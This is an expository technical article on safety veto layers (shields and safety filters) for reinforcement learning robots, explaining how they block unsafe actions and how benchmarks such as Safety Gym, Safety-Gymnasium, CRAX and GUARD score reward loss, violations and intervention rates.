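# Measuring what a safety veto layer costs a reinforcement learning agent: interventions, lost reward and what the scores hide

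## What is a veto layer, and what can it cost?

A veto layer sits between a reinforcement learning policy and its environment. It checks every action the policy proposes and blocks or changes the ones it classes as unsafe. Researchers in formal verification call these layers shields, control engineers mostly call them safety filters, and some aerospace researchers use the term run time assurance. With a veto layer, the policy can learn its task by ordinary means while a separate component handles safety. But the layer can block harmless actions and miss harmful ones. A policy trained with the layer may also be unfit to run without it.

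### A robot, a goal and some hazards

Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One of its robots, Car, has two wheels with separate motors and a third that rolls freely. In the Goal task, the car must drive to a goal area on a floor dotted with circles called hazards. Hazards don't block the car, so driving through one is sometimes the quickest way to the goal.

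At each time step, the *state* $s$ describes the situation, here the car's position and speed and the locations of the goal and the hazards. The *action* $a$ is a pair of motor commands, each between −1 and 1. The environment then moves the car and gives a *reward* $r$, here a bonus for getting closer to the goal and another for arriving. The *policy* $\pi$ is the rule that picks an action in each state, usually a neural network. An *episode* is one run from a starting layout to a time limit, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards. (Many papers multiply later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1.) The agent learns by trying actions and shifting the policy towards those that lead to higher returns.

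Nothing so far discourages the car from driving through hazards. Ray and colleagues track safety with a separate signal, the *cost* $c$, which by default is 1 on a step with an unsafe event and 0 otherwise. They give two reasons for not subtracting a penalty from the reward instead. First, a designer cannot work out in advance which penalty will produce the wanted level of safety. If it is too small, the car learns to ignore hazards, and if it is too large, the car may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that eventually yields a safe policy does not keep the car safe while it is still learning.

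### An average limit, or no failure ever

With reward and cost apart, the standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost per episode is at most $d$, a cost limit that a human chooses.

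Because the constraint limits only the expected cost, it doesn't distinguish frequent small costs from rare large ones. Suppose $d = 10$. A car that clips the edge of a hazard for 10 steps in every episode meets the limit, and so does a car that drives cleanly through 99 episodes and then spends 1,000 steps inside a hazard in the hundredth.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object to exactly this: a limit on the average permits rare catastrophes on individual runs. They name a set $\mathcal{F}$ of failure states and demand that the agent never enter it:

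$$\Pr[s_t \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for all } t] = 1$$

Some formulations fall in between. One in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps a cost budget but requires every episode to stay within it with probability 1, which rules out the second car above. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes a ban on visiting certain states from a limit that applies at each step.

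The strict demand changes what counts as an unsafe action. If a car is heading for a hazard at full speed and its braking distance exceeds the gap, no later action will help, so a layer that intervenes only at the edge of the hazard is too late. The layer has to keep the car inside a smaller region where, from every state, some action is certain to keep the car in the region. Control theorists call such a region a controlled-invariant set. Oh and colleagues write $\Omega^*$ for the largest such set that contains no failure state, and they call an action safe if every state it could lead to lies in $\Omega^*$.

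Many veto layers are built to meet the strict demand, but many benchmarks score average cost. A layer can therefore do well on a benchmark without meeting that demand.

### The veto loop

With a layer in place, each time step runs as follows:

1. The environment presents the state $s$.
2. The task policy proposes an action $a$.
3. The layer computes the executed action, $\phi(s,a)$.
4. The environment responds to $\phi(s,a)$ alone, with a reward, a cost and a next state.

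The layer passes the proposed action $a$ when $\phi(s,a) = a$; otherwise, the step counts as an intervention. This notation comes from Oh and colleagues, who call a filter perfect if $\phi(s,a)$ is always a safe action and $\phi(s,a) = a$ whenever $a$ is already safe. Such a filter changes only unsafe actions, so it is as permissive as a safe layer can be.

Real layers fall short of this, and the kind of mistake they make depends on how they work. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) deals with layers that pass only actions they can verify as safe. The verified actions are a subset of the truly safe ones, so such a layer may block safe actions but never passes unsafe ones. A learned layer can make both mistakes. The robotics paper *FAITH* (2026) proves a result for a perfect filter but notes that its own learned filter only approximates one, so the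 result is not guaranteed to hold for the controller that runs.

To the policy, the layer is part of the environment. If the policy commands full speed near a hazard, the car moves at less than full speed, and the policy can learn this as it learns any other fact about the car. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this arrangement with one in which the layer is the last stage of the policy, so that the training signal passes back through it.

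### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues sort veto layers by what they do to the action. Suppose the car is close to a hazard, and the only safe actions are those whose two motor commands add up to at most 0.8. The policy outputs (1.0, 1.0), which is full speed ahead.

*Replacement* discards the proposed action and uses a safe one that need not resemble it. The safe action may come from a failsafe controller, which here would brake, or the layer may pick one at random.

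*Projection* looks for the safe action nearest to the proposal:

$$\phi(s,a) = \arg\min_{\hat a} \; \lVert \hat a - a \rVert \quad \text{subject to } \hat a \text{ being safe in } s$$

In the example, projection gives (0.4, 0.4), and the car continues in the same direction more slowly. A proposal of (0.9, 0.5) becomes (0.6, 0.2), which preserves the turn. Projection therefore keeps more of the proposed action, but it needs a sensible measure of distance between actions and an optimisation problem that the layer can solve at every step. It can also turn different proposals into the same action, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. For example, (1.0, 1.0) and (0.7, 0.7) both become (0.4, 0.4) and earn the same reward, so the policy can't learn from the reward that the first proposal was further from safe.

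*Masking* removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. If a policy gives probability 0.5 to driving forward, 0.3 to turning left and 0.2 to turning right, and driving forward is unsafe, the mask removes it and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4. Masking is harder with continuous actions. Krasowski and colleagues shrink the whole range of commands to fit inside a box of verified ones, which can exclude safe actions outside the box. Masking also requires the layer to know the set of safe actions in advance, whereas replacement can work with just a check on the proposed action and one known safe substitute. A masked policy never proposes a forbidden action, so a simple count of interventions would be zero however much the mask restricts the agent.

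*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the terms pre-shielding for masking and post-shielding for layers that overwrite an action the agent has already chosen. Neither works in a state with no safe action. The practical answer is then to relax the safety requirement, if the application allows it.

### What decides the veto

A layer also needs a way to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. The most rigorous way is to compute the answer in advance from a *verified model*. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the procedure for a drone on a grid of cells. The procedure first marks the collision states. Then it marks every state from which the wind could push the drone into a marked state, whatever the drone does, and repeats this step until there are no more states to mark. At run time, the layer allows only actions that are sure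 to keep the drone in unmarked states.

Where no action is free of risk, a probabilistic version allows any action after which the drone, if it then acts as safely as possible, has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of colliding within $h$ steps. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates this kind of construction. The software computes a risk for every pair of state and action, and the user sets the threshold $\varepsilon$. The threshold does not cap the total risk, however, because each check counts only future risk and leaves out the risks the drone has already taken. A policy that takes the allowed risk at every step can therefore end up with a total risk well above $\varepsilon$. The guarantee also depends on the model, because the shield will let the drone enter any state that the model wrongly lists as harmless.

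Such tables become unmanageable for the car, whose sensors return more than 40 continuous numbers. A second method is to *simulate a fallback*. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) review three versions of this method. In two, the layer predicts what happens if the car follows the task policy for a short time and then switches to a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a halt. It accepts the proposal only if the whole predicted path avoids the hazards and ends in a state known to be safe. Model predictive shielding tests a single switching time, one control interval ahead. The gatekeeper method searches for the latest switching time that passes the test. Kim and colleagues prove that it accepts the policy's proposal in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more.

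A reported weakness of the veto layer is that it allows an action only if the backup, such as braking, would still succeed. A car steering briskly around a hazard might clear it with room to spare, but the layer vetoes the turn if braking halfway through would send the car sliding into the hazard.

The last method replaces the model with a learned estimate, the *constraint critic*. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a neural network to approximate

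$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{\infty} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,t'-t}\, c_{t'} \;\middle|\; s_t, a_t\right]$$

Episodes in their setting end at the first violation, so with $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$ this is the probability that a violation ever happens. A smaller value gives distant violations less weight. The veto rule is a comparison with a threshold:

$$\phi(s,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) \le \varepsilon_{\text{risk}} \\ a_{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

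Here $a_{\text{rec}}$ comes from a recovery policy, a second network trained only to lower $Q_{\text{risk}}$. The critic learns first from recorded examples of violations and then from the agent's own experience. At each recorded step, training moves the critic's estimate towards 1 if a violation occurred, and otherwise towards its own discounted estimate for the next step. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) applies a similar threshold test to an estimated probability of failure.

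A critic can work from camera images because it needs no equations of motion. But it makes both false alarms, which reduce reward, and missed alarms, which reduce safety. Lowering $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ leads to fewer missed alarms but more false ones.

A layer's method of detecting danger does not determine how it responds. For instance, the filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses a critic to detect unsafe proposals, then searches for the nearest action that the critic accepts. It hands control to a fallback policy only if the search fails.

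### The quantities at stake

Write $J_r$ for average return and $J_c$ for average cost per episode. The reward loss is

$$J_r(\text{baseline}) - J_r(\text{with the layer})$$

and it means little until the baseline has a name. The intervention rate is the share of time steps on which $\phi(s_t,a_t) \ne a_t$. The remaining violations are whatever $J_c$ the layer fails to prevent. The last quantity is how the policy behaves once the layer is gone.

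A useless layer can score well on any one of these measures. A layer that always brakes brings the safety cost close to zero, but it does the same to the return. A layer that lets every action through has no interventions and no reward loss. Even a sound layer can do badly when paired with the wrong policy. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes chattering, in which a policy that ignores the filter keeps pushing against a constraint and the filter keeps correcting it.

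### Four test conditions

The layer can be on or off during training, and on or off when the trained policy runs. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained agents with and without a layer and evaluated each agent both ways. This gives four conditions, each named with the training setting first.

| Condition | Layer in training | Layer in deployment | What runs |
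|---|---|---|---|
| off/off | off | off | The ordinary policy, with no protection at any point |
| off/on | off | on | A policy that meets the layer for the first time |
| on/on | on | on | A policy together with the layer it learned behind |
| on/off | on | off | The same policy with its layer removed |

Most designs use the setups in the middle rows. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls off/on a deployment-only filter, which is simple to build but risks leaving the policy without ever learning to be safe. Oh and colleagues recommend on/on, with the same filter throughout. Few designers would choose on/off for a real robot, but it is a useful test. Hamilton and colleagues use a large drop from on/on to on/off to detect dependence, which means that the policy needs its layer to be safe and successful.

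Going from off/off to off/on leaves the policy unchanged, so the difference in return is what a policy trained without the layer loses when the layer is switched on. Going from off/off to on/on also changes what the policy learned, so the difference mixes the two effects. In both cases, off/off can be a misleading baseline because its return may include reward that the car earned by cutting through hazards, which no safe policy could have collected.

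## How do Safety Gym and its successors score reward and violations?

Safety Gym is a set of simulated tasks and a protocol for scoring agents trained on them. Its successors have changed the tasks and some of the scoring calculations, but they still measure reward and cost separately and compare agents on the average of each. Neither Safety Gym nor the three later benchmarks discussed below count interventions.

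### Tasks and costs

Ray and colleagues combine three robots with three tasks. Besides Car, the robots are Point, which has one control for turning and one for driving, and Doggo, which walks on four legs with three controls each. In Goal, the robot has to reach a goal area, which moves to a new place each time the robot gets there. In Button, the robot presses whichever of several buttons is lit. In Push, it pushes a box to a goal area.

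Each of the nine combinations comes at three levels. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe, so researchers can use it to check that an agent can learn the task. Levels 1 and 2 make up the 18 constrained environments and add things to avoid, with many more at level 2. Apart from hazards, the robot may have to avoid fragile blocks called vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and wrong buttons. The layout changes at random before every episode, so an agent cannot memorise one safe route.

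On each step, the simulator returns a cost for each kind of object and an aggregate cost. In the 18 environments the aggregate is either 0 or 1, so an episode's cost is its number of unsafe steps. This score is easy to read but doesn't measure severity. A step in which the car hits a vase while inside a hazard counts the same as one in which it grazes the hazard's edge.

The cost score also covers only what the designers chose to penalise. The level 1 Goal environments contain one vase that the robot can hit without penalty. A veto layer that protected this vase would lose some reward and not improve the cost score.

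### Measuring violations at the end of training and along the way

The protocol has three measures. The first two are $J_r$ and $J_c$, which for the trained agent come from the end of training. The third is the cost rate, which covers the whole training run:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{all cost incurred during training}}{\text{all environment steps during training}}$$

Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at $d = 25$ per episode of 1,000 steps. An agent that averages exactly this limit over training has a cost rate of $25/1000 = 0.025$, or one unsafe step in 40, which is a loose target for a physical robot. Point and Car train for 10 million steps, so such an agent would take 250,000 unsafe steps during training.

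A veto layer added only at deployment can lower $J_c$, which measures the final policy, but it cannot lower $\rho_c$, which measures the training run, because the training costs have already occurred.

Ray and colleagues expected some readers to object to the cost rate, and they give several reasons for it. A lower rate means fewer unsafe events per step. Unlike a total, the rate can be compared between runs of different lengths. It also counts every unsafe step, whereas a measure of the excess over the limit would treat an episode with 24 unsafe steps the same as one with none. The rate is also easy to relate to the limit $d$, because the average training episode met the limit if $\rho_c T_{\text{ep}} \le d$, where $T_{\text{ep}}$ is the average episode length.

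They also concede that a dangerous start can have little effect on the rate if the run is very long, and that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same rate as a steady run, even though the steady run is clearly preferable.

A single average hides how widely costs vary between episodes, even though this can differ between methods. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined how episode costs were spread around the limit during training. PPO-Lagrangian, a common method that adjusts a penalty on cost as it learns, produced more episodes far above the limit and more far below it than CPO, a rival method.

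A newer measure responds to such swings. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark released in June 2026, add up only the cost above the limit. Write $\hat C(t)$ for the agent's average episode cost after $t$ training steps. For training between steps $T_0$ and $T_1$, the cumulative violation is

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\!\big(\hat C(t) - d,\; 0\big)\, dt$$

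This is the average overshoot as a fraction of the limit. Three invented runs, with $d = 25$ and 1,000-step episodes, show how it differs from the cost rate:

| Average episode cost during training | Cost rate | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 throughout | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0 for half of training, 50 for the other half | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| 5 throughout | 0.005 | 0 |

The cost rate doesn't distinguish the first two runs, and cumulative violation doesn't distinguish the first from the third. Each measure shows a difference that the other doesn't, so it makes sense to report both. Both also start from averages, so neither reveals rare disasters. A later section therefore covers tail measures.

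Tomilin and colleagues computed cumulative violation for four algorithms on their eight easiest tasks. In one, a humanoid robot has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. On this task, all four algorithms ended training within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it earlier. P3O exceeded it the most, with an average overshoot larger than the limit itself. P3O also learned fastest by mean score, so a table of final results would have made it look better than its training record justifies.

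A fixed cost limit allows less cost per step when episodes are longer. CRAX sets $d = 25$ for every task, but its episodes last from 200 to 2,000 steps, so the permitted average cost per step ranges from 0.125 in the shortest task to 0.0125 in the longest. Some of its costs also grow with how deep the robot goes into a hazard, so a cost of 25 does not always mean 25 unsafe steps.

### Ranking agents, and the 2019 results

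Ray and colleagues compare two agents on one task by first checking whether each meets the cost limit. An agent that meets it ranks above one that doesn't, whatever their returns. If both meet it after equal amounts of training, one dominates the other when it is at least as good on return and cost rate and strictly better on one of them. The rule doesn't rank two agents that both break the limit, or two that meet it when one has the higher return and the other has the lower cost rate.

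Comparing algorithms across 18 environments requires a common scale. Ray and colleagues take the final results of PPO, a standard algorithm that here ignores cost entirely, as the reference in each environment $E$. Writing these reference values as $J_r^E$, $J_c^E$ and $\rho_c^E$, the normalised scores are

$$\bar J_r = \frac{J_r}{J_r^E}, \qquad \bar M_c = \frac{\max(0,\, J_c - d)}{\max(\epsilon,\, J_c^E - d)}, \qquad \bar\rho_c = \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^E}$$

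with $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ to prevent division by zero. Suppose PPO's average cost is 65 and the limit is 25. An agent with an average cost of 29 exceeds the limit by 4 where PPO exceeds it by 40, so its normalised violation is 0.1. Any agent at or below the limit scores 0.

The algorithms they tested handle cost in different ways. TRPO is another standard method that ignores it. The two Lagrangian methods subtract a penalty $\lambda$ times the cost from the objective, and they raise $\lambda$ while the agent is over the limit and lower it while the agent is under. CPO instead tries to calculate, at each update, a change to the policy that respects the limit. Averaged over the 18 environments, with three random seeds (independent training runs) in each, the results were:

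| Algorithm | Return $\bar J_r$ | Violation $\bar M_c$ | Cost rate $\bar\rho_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO kept most of the return but stayed well over the limit, which Ray and colleagues attribute to errors in its approximations. The Lagrangian methods came close to zero violation, so both rank above CPO despite their much lower returns. Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate.

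The 0.24 is an average over very different cases, so the 76% loss of reward it implies is not simply the reward an agent must give up to be safe. PPO-Lagrangian's normalised return was 0.348 on the Point robot and 0.0 on Doggo. Unconstrained PPO could make Doggo walk, but the constrained methods mostly failed to learn to walk safely. Some of the loss therefore comes from this failure to learn and some from reward that PPO collected by cutting through hazards, and the normalised return does not show how much comes from each.

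These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warned readers not to treat the results as the best each algorithm could do.

### A fixed reference for cost

Ji and colleagues rebuilt Safety Gym as Safety-Gymnasium, using a maintained version of its physics simulator. Safety-Gymnasium keeps the three original robots and adds a racing car and a four-legged robot called Ant. Its new tasks include circling inside a boundary and running under a speed limit. It also has tasks with camera images, several agents or robotic hands. Ji and colleagues ran the 16 algorithms in an accompanying library, SafePO, on 54 environments.

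They still divide reward by PPO's, but they divide cost by the limit:

$$\bar J^C = \frac{J_c}{d}$$

An agent meets the limit if this score is at most 1. In the example above, an average cost of 29 scores 1.16. Unlike Safety Gym's violation score, this score doesn't depend on PPO's cost. If PPO's cost rose from 65 to 425, Safety Gym's score for the same agent would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, although the agent had not become any safer. The newer score would stay at 1.16. However, the results tables in *Safety-Gymnasium* leave out the cost rate, so they describe the final policies but not the harm done in training them.

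The main result is that PPO-Lagrangian cut cost by 98% and reward by 45% compared with PPO on the six single-robot speed-limit tasks. Ji and colleagues' own table has exceptions to their statement that every safe algorithm met the cost limit on these tasks. For instance, TRPO-Lagrangian's average cost on the humanoid was 2.38 times the limit.

Results varied more on the navigation tasks. On the level 1 Goal task with the Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian kept 72% of PPO's reward at 0.91 of the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian kept 47% and exceeded the limit by half. The implementation also affected whether an algorithm met the limit. When Ji and colleagues ran OpenAI's earlier implementation of PPO-Lagrangian on the same task, it kept 66% of PPO's reward and stayed within the limit, at 0.77 of it.

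Dividing by PPO's reward can also inflate a score when PPO does poorly. In the Point robot's level 1 Push task, the safe algorithm RCPO scored 5.30, as if the constraint had raised reward more than fivefold. The raw returns were 4.35 for RCPO and 0.82 for PPO, which had barely learned the task. An average over many tasks can include such a ratio without showing that it came from a weak baseline.

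### Where constrained agents stood in 2026

CRAX runs simulation and training on a graphics processor. Its peak simulation speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium in a comparison on three tasks. This speed let Tomilin and colleagues train every algorithm for 500 million steps with ten seeds per task, far more than the earlier benchmarks used. They tested seven safe algorithms and plain PPO on eight tasks at three levels, 24 settings in all.

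The summary gives two numbers for each algorithm. The first is the share of settings in which it was safe, meaning its final average cost was below 25. The second is its number of wins, meaning settings in which it had the highest reward of all the safe algorithms. No algorithm led on both. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 96% of settings but won only 2. P3O, which raises a cost penalty while the agent is over the limit, was safe in 71% and won 8. FOCOPS, which restricts how far each update can move the policy, was safe in 83% and won 6. Agents that learned from camera images did worse on both reward and safety, and on five of the eight tasks no method learned anything useful from images.

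Plain PPO also won in two settings, although it ignores cost. In both, the most rewarding behaviour happened to stay under the cost limit, so there was little or nothing for the constraint to prevent. For the same reason, a veto layer tested there could appear to sacrifice almost no reward.

Because the cut-off is strict, a small difference in cost can decide which method wins. In the easiest Goal task, FOCOPS had the highest reward of any constrained method, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 was just over the limit. PPO-Lagrangian won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. The uncertainty in the scores on this task is around 5% of the mean, much larger than the 0.2 difference in cost between the two methods. Ray and colleagues had used a looser standard, accepting an average violation "within noise of zero".

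CRAX also helps in judging how reliable the older tables are. Tomilin and colleagues trained each algorithm with 20 seeds on the easiest tasks and measured the 95% confidence interval for smaller numbers of seeds. On average, its half-width was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval with three seeds was too narrow because those seeds happened to agree closely. These percentages may not apply exactly to Safety Gym, but its results use three seeds per environment, so small differences in them deserve little weight.

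Tuning can matter even more than seeds. PPO-based methods have a clip setting that limits how much one update can change the policy. On the easiest Push task, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three constrained algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81, with costs still close to 25. Unconstrained PPO had scored 64.5 with the original setting, so the constrained algorithms' reward loss against that baseline would be negative, but only because nobody had tuned the baseline the same way.

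The chosen limit also affects how much reward the agent loses. When Tomilin and colleagues retrained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15 and 35, tightening the limit by 10 lowered reward much more than loosening it by 10 raised it. A reward loss measured at one value of $d$ therefore applies only to that limit.

### How veto layers score

The safe algorithms in those results all build cost into policy training, and none has a separate component that checks actions. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tests two such components. It extends Safety Gym with more robots, moving hazards and tasks such as chasing a target. Every algorithm in it builds on TRPO, so differences in score come mainly from how each one handles cost.

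The first veto layer, Safe Layer, predicts the next cost as the current cost plus a linear function of the action. It then projects the proposed action onto the nearest one whose predicted cost is within the limit. The second, Unrolling Safety Layer or USL, uses a constraint critic $Q_C(s,a)$. It repeatedly nudges the action in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate:

$$a \leftarrow a - \frac{\eta}{Z}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\big[Q_C(s,a) - d\big]$$

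Here $\eta$ sets the step size and $Z$ rescales the gradient. Both layers learn from examples of danger, so Zhao and colleagues ran the first third of training without protection.

The experiments used a cost limit of zero and two seeds. The table gives return and average episode cost for four robots in a Goal task with eight fixed hazards.

| Robot | TRPO, no protection | TRPO-Lagrangian | Safe Layer | USL |
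|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 26.2 / 7.5 | 25.5 / 2.5 | 19.1 / 3.5 | 24.7 / 7.0 |
| Drone | 19.6 / 1.7 | 17.5 / 1.0 | 11.0 / 0.2 | 17.4 / 1.1 |
| Three-joint arm | 19.9 / 23.9 | 6.1 / 2.1 | 4.2 / 0.5 | 15.7 / 8.7 |
| Ant | 59.4 / 8.0 | 35.0 / 2.8 | 24.1 / 46.0 | 59.2 / 9.2 |

Zhao and colleagues write in one passage that the action-correcting methods reduce cost better than the others, and in another that these methods have the weakest safety performance. The results differ by robot, which may explain why both statements appear. On the drone and the arm, Safe Layer had the lowest cost in the table but also lost the most reward. On Ant, it lost more than half the reward, and its cost was nearly six times that of the unprotected agent.

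The likely reason is the linear prediction. It works for a robot whose motion responds simply to its controls, but a walking robot's next contact with the ground depends on its joints in a far more complicated way. A single row is weak evidence with only two seeds, but Safe Layer ended with a higher cost than unprotected TRPO on all four legged robots in this task. A learned veto layer can therefore do worse than no layer, even on cost, the measure it is meant to improve.

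The Safe Layer results also show why the cost rate should be reported alongside the final cost. Safe Layer's final cost was less than a quarter of TRPO-Lagrangian's, but its cost rate over training was twice as high, 0.0115 against 0.0057. The unprotected first third of training could account for most of Safe Layer's rate, since a third of unprotected TRPO's cost rate of 0.0293 is about 0.0098.

No method in the table reached the zero limit, so all of them fail under Safety Gym's ranking rule, which cannot order them. Zhao and colleagues instead divide each method's reward and cost by TRPO's and cap the reward ratio at 1. The cap removes outliers like RCPO's 5.30, but it also hides any real gain over TRPO.

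### Sensitivity to the action scale

Ray and colleagues warned that they had chosen the scale of each robot's controls partly by hand and were not sure that the choices were good. Projection methods, which move an action to the nearest safe one, can be sensitive to this scale because it determines which action counts as nearest.

In the earlier car example, the two motor commands could add up to at most 0.8, and projection changed (0.9, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.2), which kept the turn. Suppose a designer rescales the left motor's commands so that 0.5 produces the force that 1.0 did before. The same proposal becomes (0.45, 0.5), and the safety condition becomes $2a_1 + a_2 \le 0.8$. The nearest safe action is then (0.21, 0.38), or (0.42, 0.38) in the old units, so the car drives almost straight ahead.

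Both corrections satisfy the same constraint on the same car, but they lead to different paths and probably to different returns. So part of a measured reward loss can come from the choice of units. Ray and colleagues suggest looking for action scales with physical meaning, such as scales where equal distances correspond to equal amounts of energy.

### Logging interventions

Safety Gym's protocol doesn't measure how often a veto layer intervenes. GUARD reports the same three measures as Safety Gym, even for its two veto layers. *Safety-Gymnasium* reports reward and cost, and CRAX adds learning speed and cumulative violation.

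At each step, the simulator receives one action and returns an observation, a reward and the costs. With a veto layer in place, it receives only the executed action, so it cannot compare that action with the one the agent proposed. To measure an intervention rate, an experimenter has to record both actions inside the layer, before the call to the simulator.

Without such a record, USL's results on Ant are hard to interpret. Its return and cost were both close to those of unprotected TRPO, perhaps because the layer rarely changed an action, or perhaps because it changed many actions to no effect. The first problem would call for a more sensitive critic and the second for better corrections, but the three published measures don't show which problem occurred.

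The record also has to start with the command after it has been limited to the motors' range. In the Safety-Gymnasium setup that Tomilin and colleagues used for comparison, the policy can output commands beyond that range, and the simulator cuts them back. An experimenter who compared the raw output with what the motors received would therefore count interventions even with no veto layer installed. This problem doesn't arise in CRAX, where the policy's own last step keeps every command within range.

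## How is an intervention counted, and what does the rate mean?

Researchers compare the logged proposed and executed actions in several ways. Some count the steps on which the two differ. Others measure how far apart they are, or add up those distances over a whole run. Masking layers need a different measure because they never receive a forbidden proposal. These measures have different units, and two of them can rank the same pair of layers in opposite order.

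### Counting altered steps

Write $\Delta_t = \phi(s_t,a_t) - a_t$ for the correction at step $t$. The intervention rate over $T$ steps is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\Delta_t \ne 0]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Krasowski and colleagues use this definition for replacement and projection layers.

With continuous actions, a layer that solves an optimisation problem may return 0.4999 when the policy asked for 0.5, so a strict count can include rounding errors. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, count a step only if the correction is large enough relative to the executed action:

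$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_t \rVert}{\lVert \phi(s_t,a_t) \rVert} \ge \epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a correction counts as an intervention if it is more than 10% of the executed action, so a large correction to a large action can go uncounted. Changing the car's motor commands from (0.06, 0.06) to (0.05, 0.05) is a 20% correction and counts. Changing them from (0.95, 0.95) to (0.9, 0.9) is five times as large in absolute terms but less than 6% of the executed action, so it doesn't count.

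The intervention rate also depends on where the layer sends the robot. Kim and colleagues tested three backup-based filters with the same hand-designed controller. The robot had to cross a narrow hallway that a moving obstacle swept repeatedly, and it could shelter in a side pocket. The intervention rate was 12.5% with gatekeeper, 44.7% with model predictive shielding and 71.2% with Backup CBF, which adjusts each command just enough to keep the backup manoeuvre available. Only gatekeeper let the robot reach the goal. The other two filters kept sending it back to the pocket, where it soon met the same obstacle again, so some of their interventions probably resulted from earlier ones.

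Some researchers count only the most drastic interventions. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, report fallbacks per 1,000 agent-steps. A fallback is a switch to a backup manoeuvre that brakes the vehicle to a standstill, and an agent-step is one vehicle for one time step. The rate therefore depends on the number of vehicles. If one of the 16 vehicles in their roundabout falls back at every time step, the rate is 62.5 per 1,000, even though the layer intervenes at every time step.

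### The size of a correction

A small correction and an emergency stop each count as one intervention. In the earlier car example, projection changed (1.0, 1.0) to (0.4, 0.4), a correction of size $\lVert \Delta_t \rVert = 0.85$. A replacement layer that put both motors into full reverse would make a correction of size 2.83.

Size depends on how the designer weighs one control against another. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee use two different weightings in the same study. Their filter looks for the action that minimises

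$$0.1\,(a - a_{\text{nom}})^2 + (\omega - \omega_{\text{nom}})^2$$

where $a$ is acceleration in m/s², $\omega$ is steering rate in rad/s, and "nom" marks the proposed values. When they train a policy behind the filter, they subtract a penalty proportional to

$$\frac{|a - a_{\text{nom}}|}{v_{\max}} + \frac{|\omega - \omega_{\text{nom}}|}{\delta_{\max}}$$

with a top speed $v_{\max}$ of 50 km/h and a largest steering angle $\delta_{\max}$ of 35°. Compare a braking correction of 5 m/s² with a steering correction of 1 rad/s. By the filter's formula the braking correction is larger, 2.5 against 1. By the penalty's formula the steering correction is larger, about 1.64 against 0.36. Neither weighting is wrong, but a reported size means little without one.

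Adding up the squared sizes gives the total correction effort over a run:

$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \Delta_t \rVert^2$$

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report the square root of this sum instead. This makes improvements look smaller, because halving the sum of squares lowers its root by only 29%. Effort also grows with the length of the run, so unlike a rate, it can be compared only between runs of equal length.

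### The room a mask leaves

For masking, Krasowski and colleagues replace the count with a ratio of volumes:

$$\frac{\bar V_{\text{episode}}}{V_{\text{ref}}}$$

The ratio divides the average volume of the set of verified actions over an episode by the volume of that set in a reference state. The reference state is the system's equilibrium, such as a pendulum balanced upright and at rest.

Near a hazard, the car's two commands may add up to at most 0.8. The full range of commands is a square of area 4, of which 3.28 is safe, so the ratio is 0.82 with open floor as the reference state. The masking method that Krasowski and colleagues tested requires a box with the same centre as the full range, and the largest safe box of that kind has area 0.64. The ratio for that mask is therefore 0.16, even though the hazard is the same.

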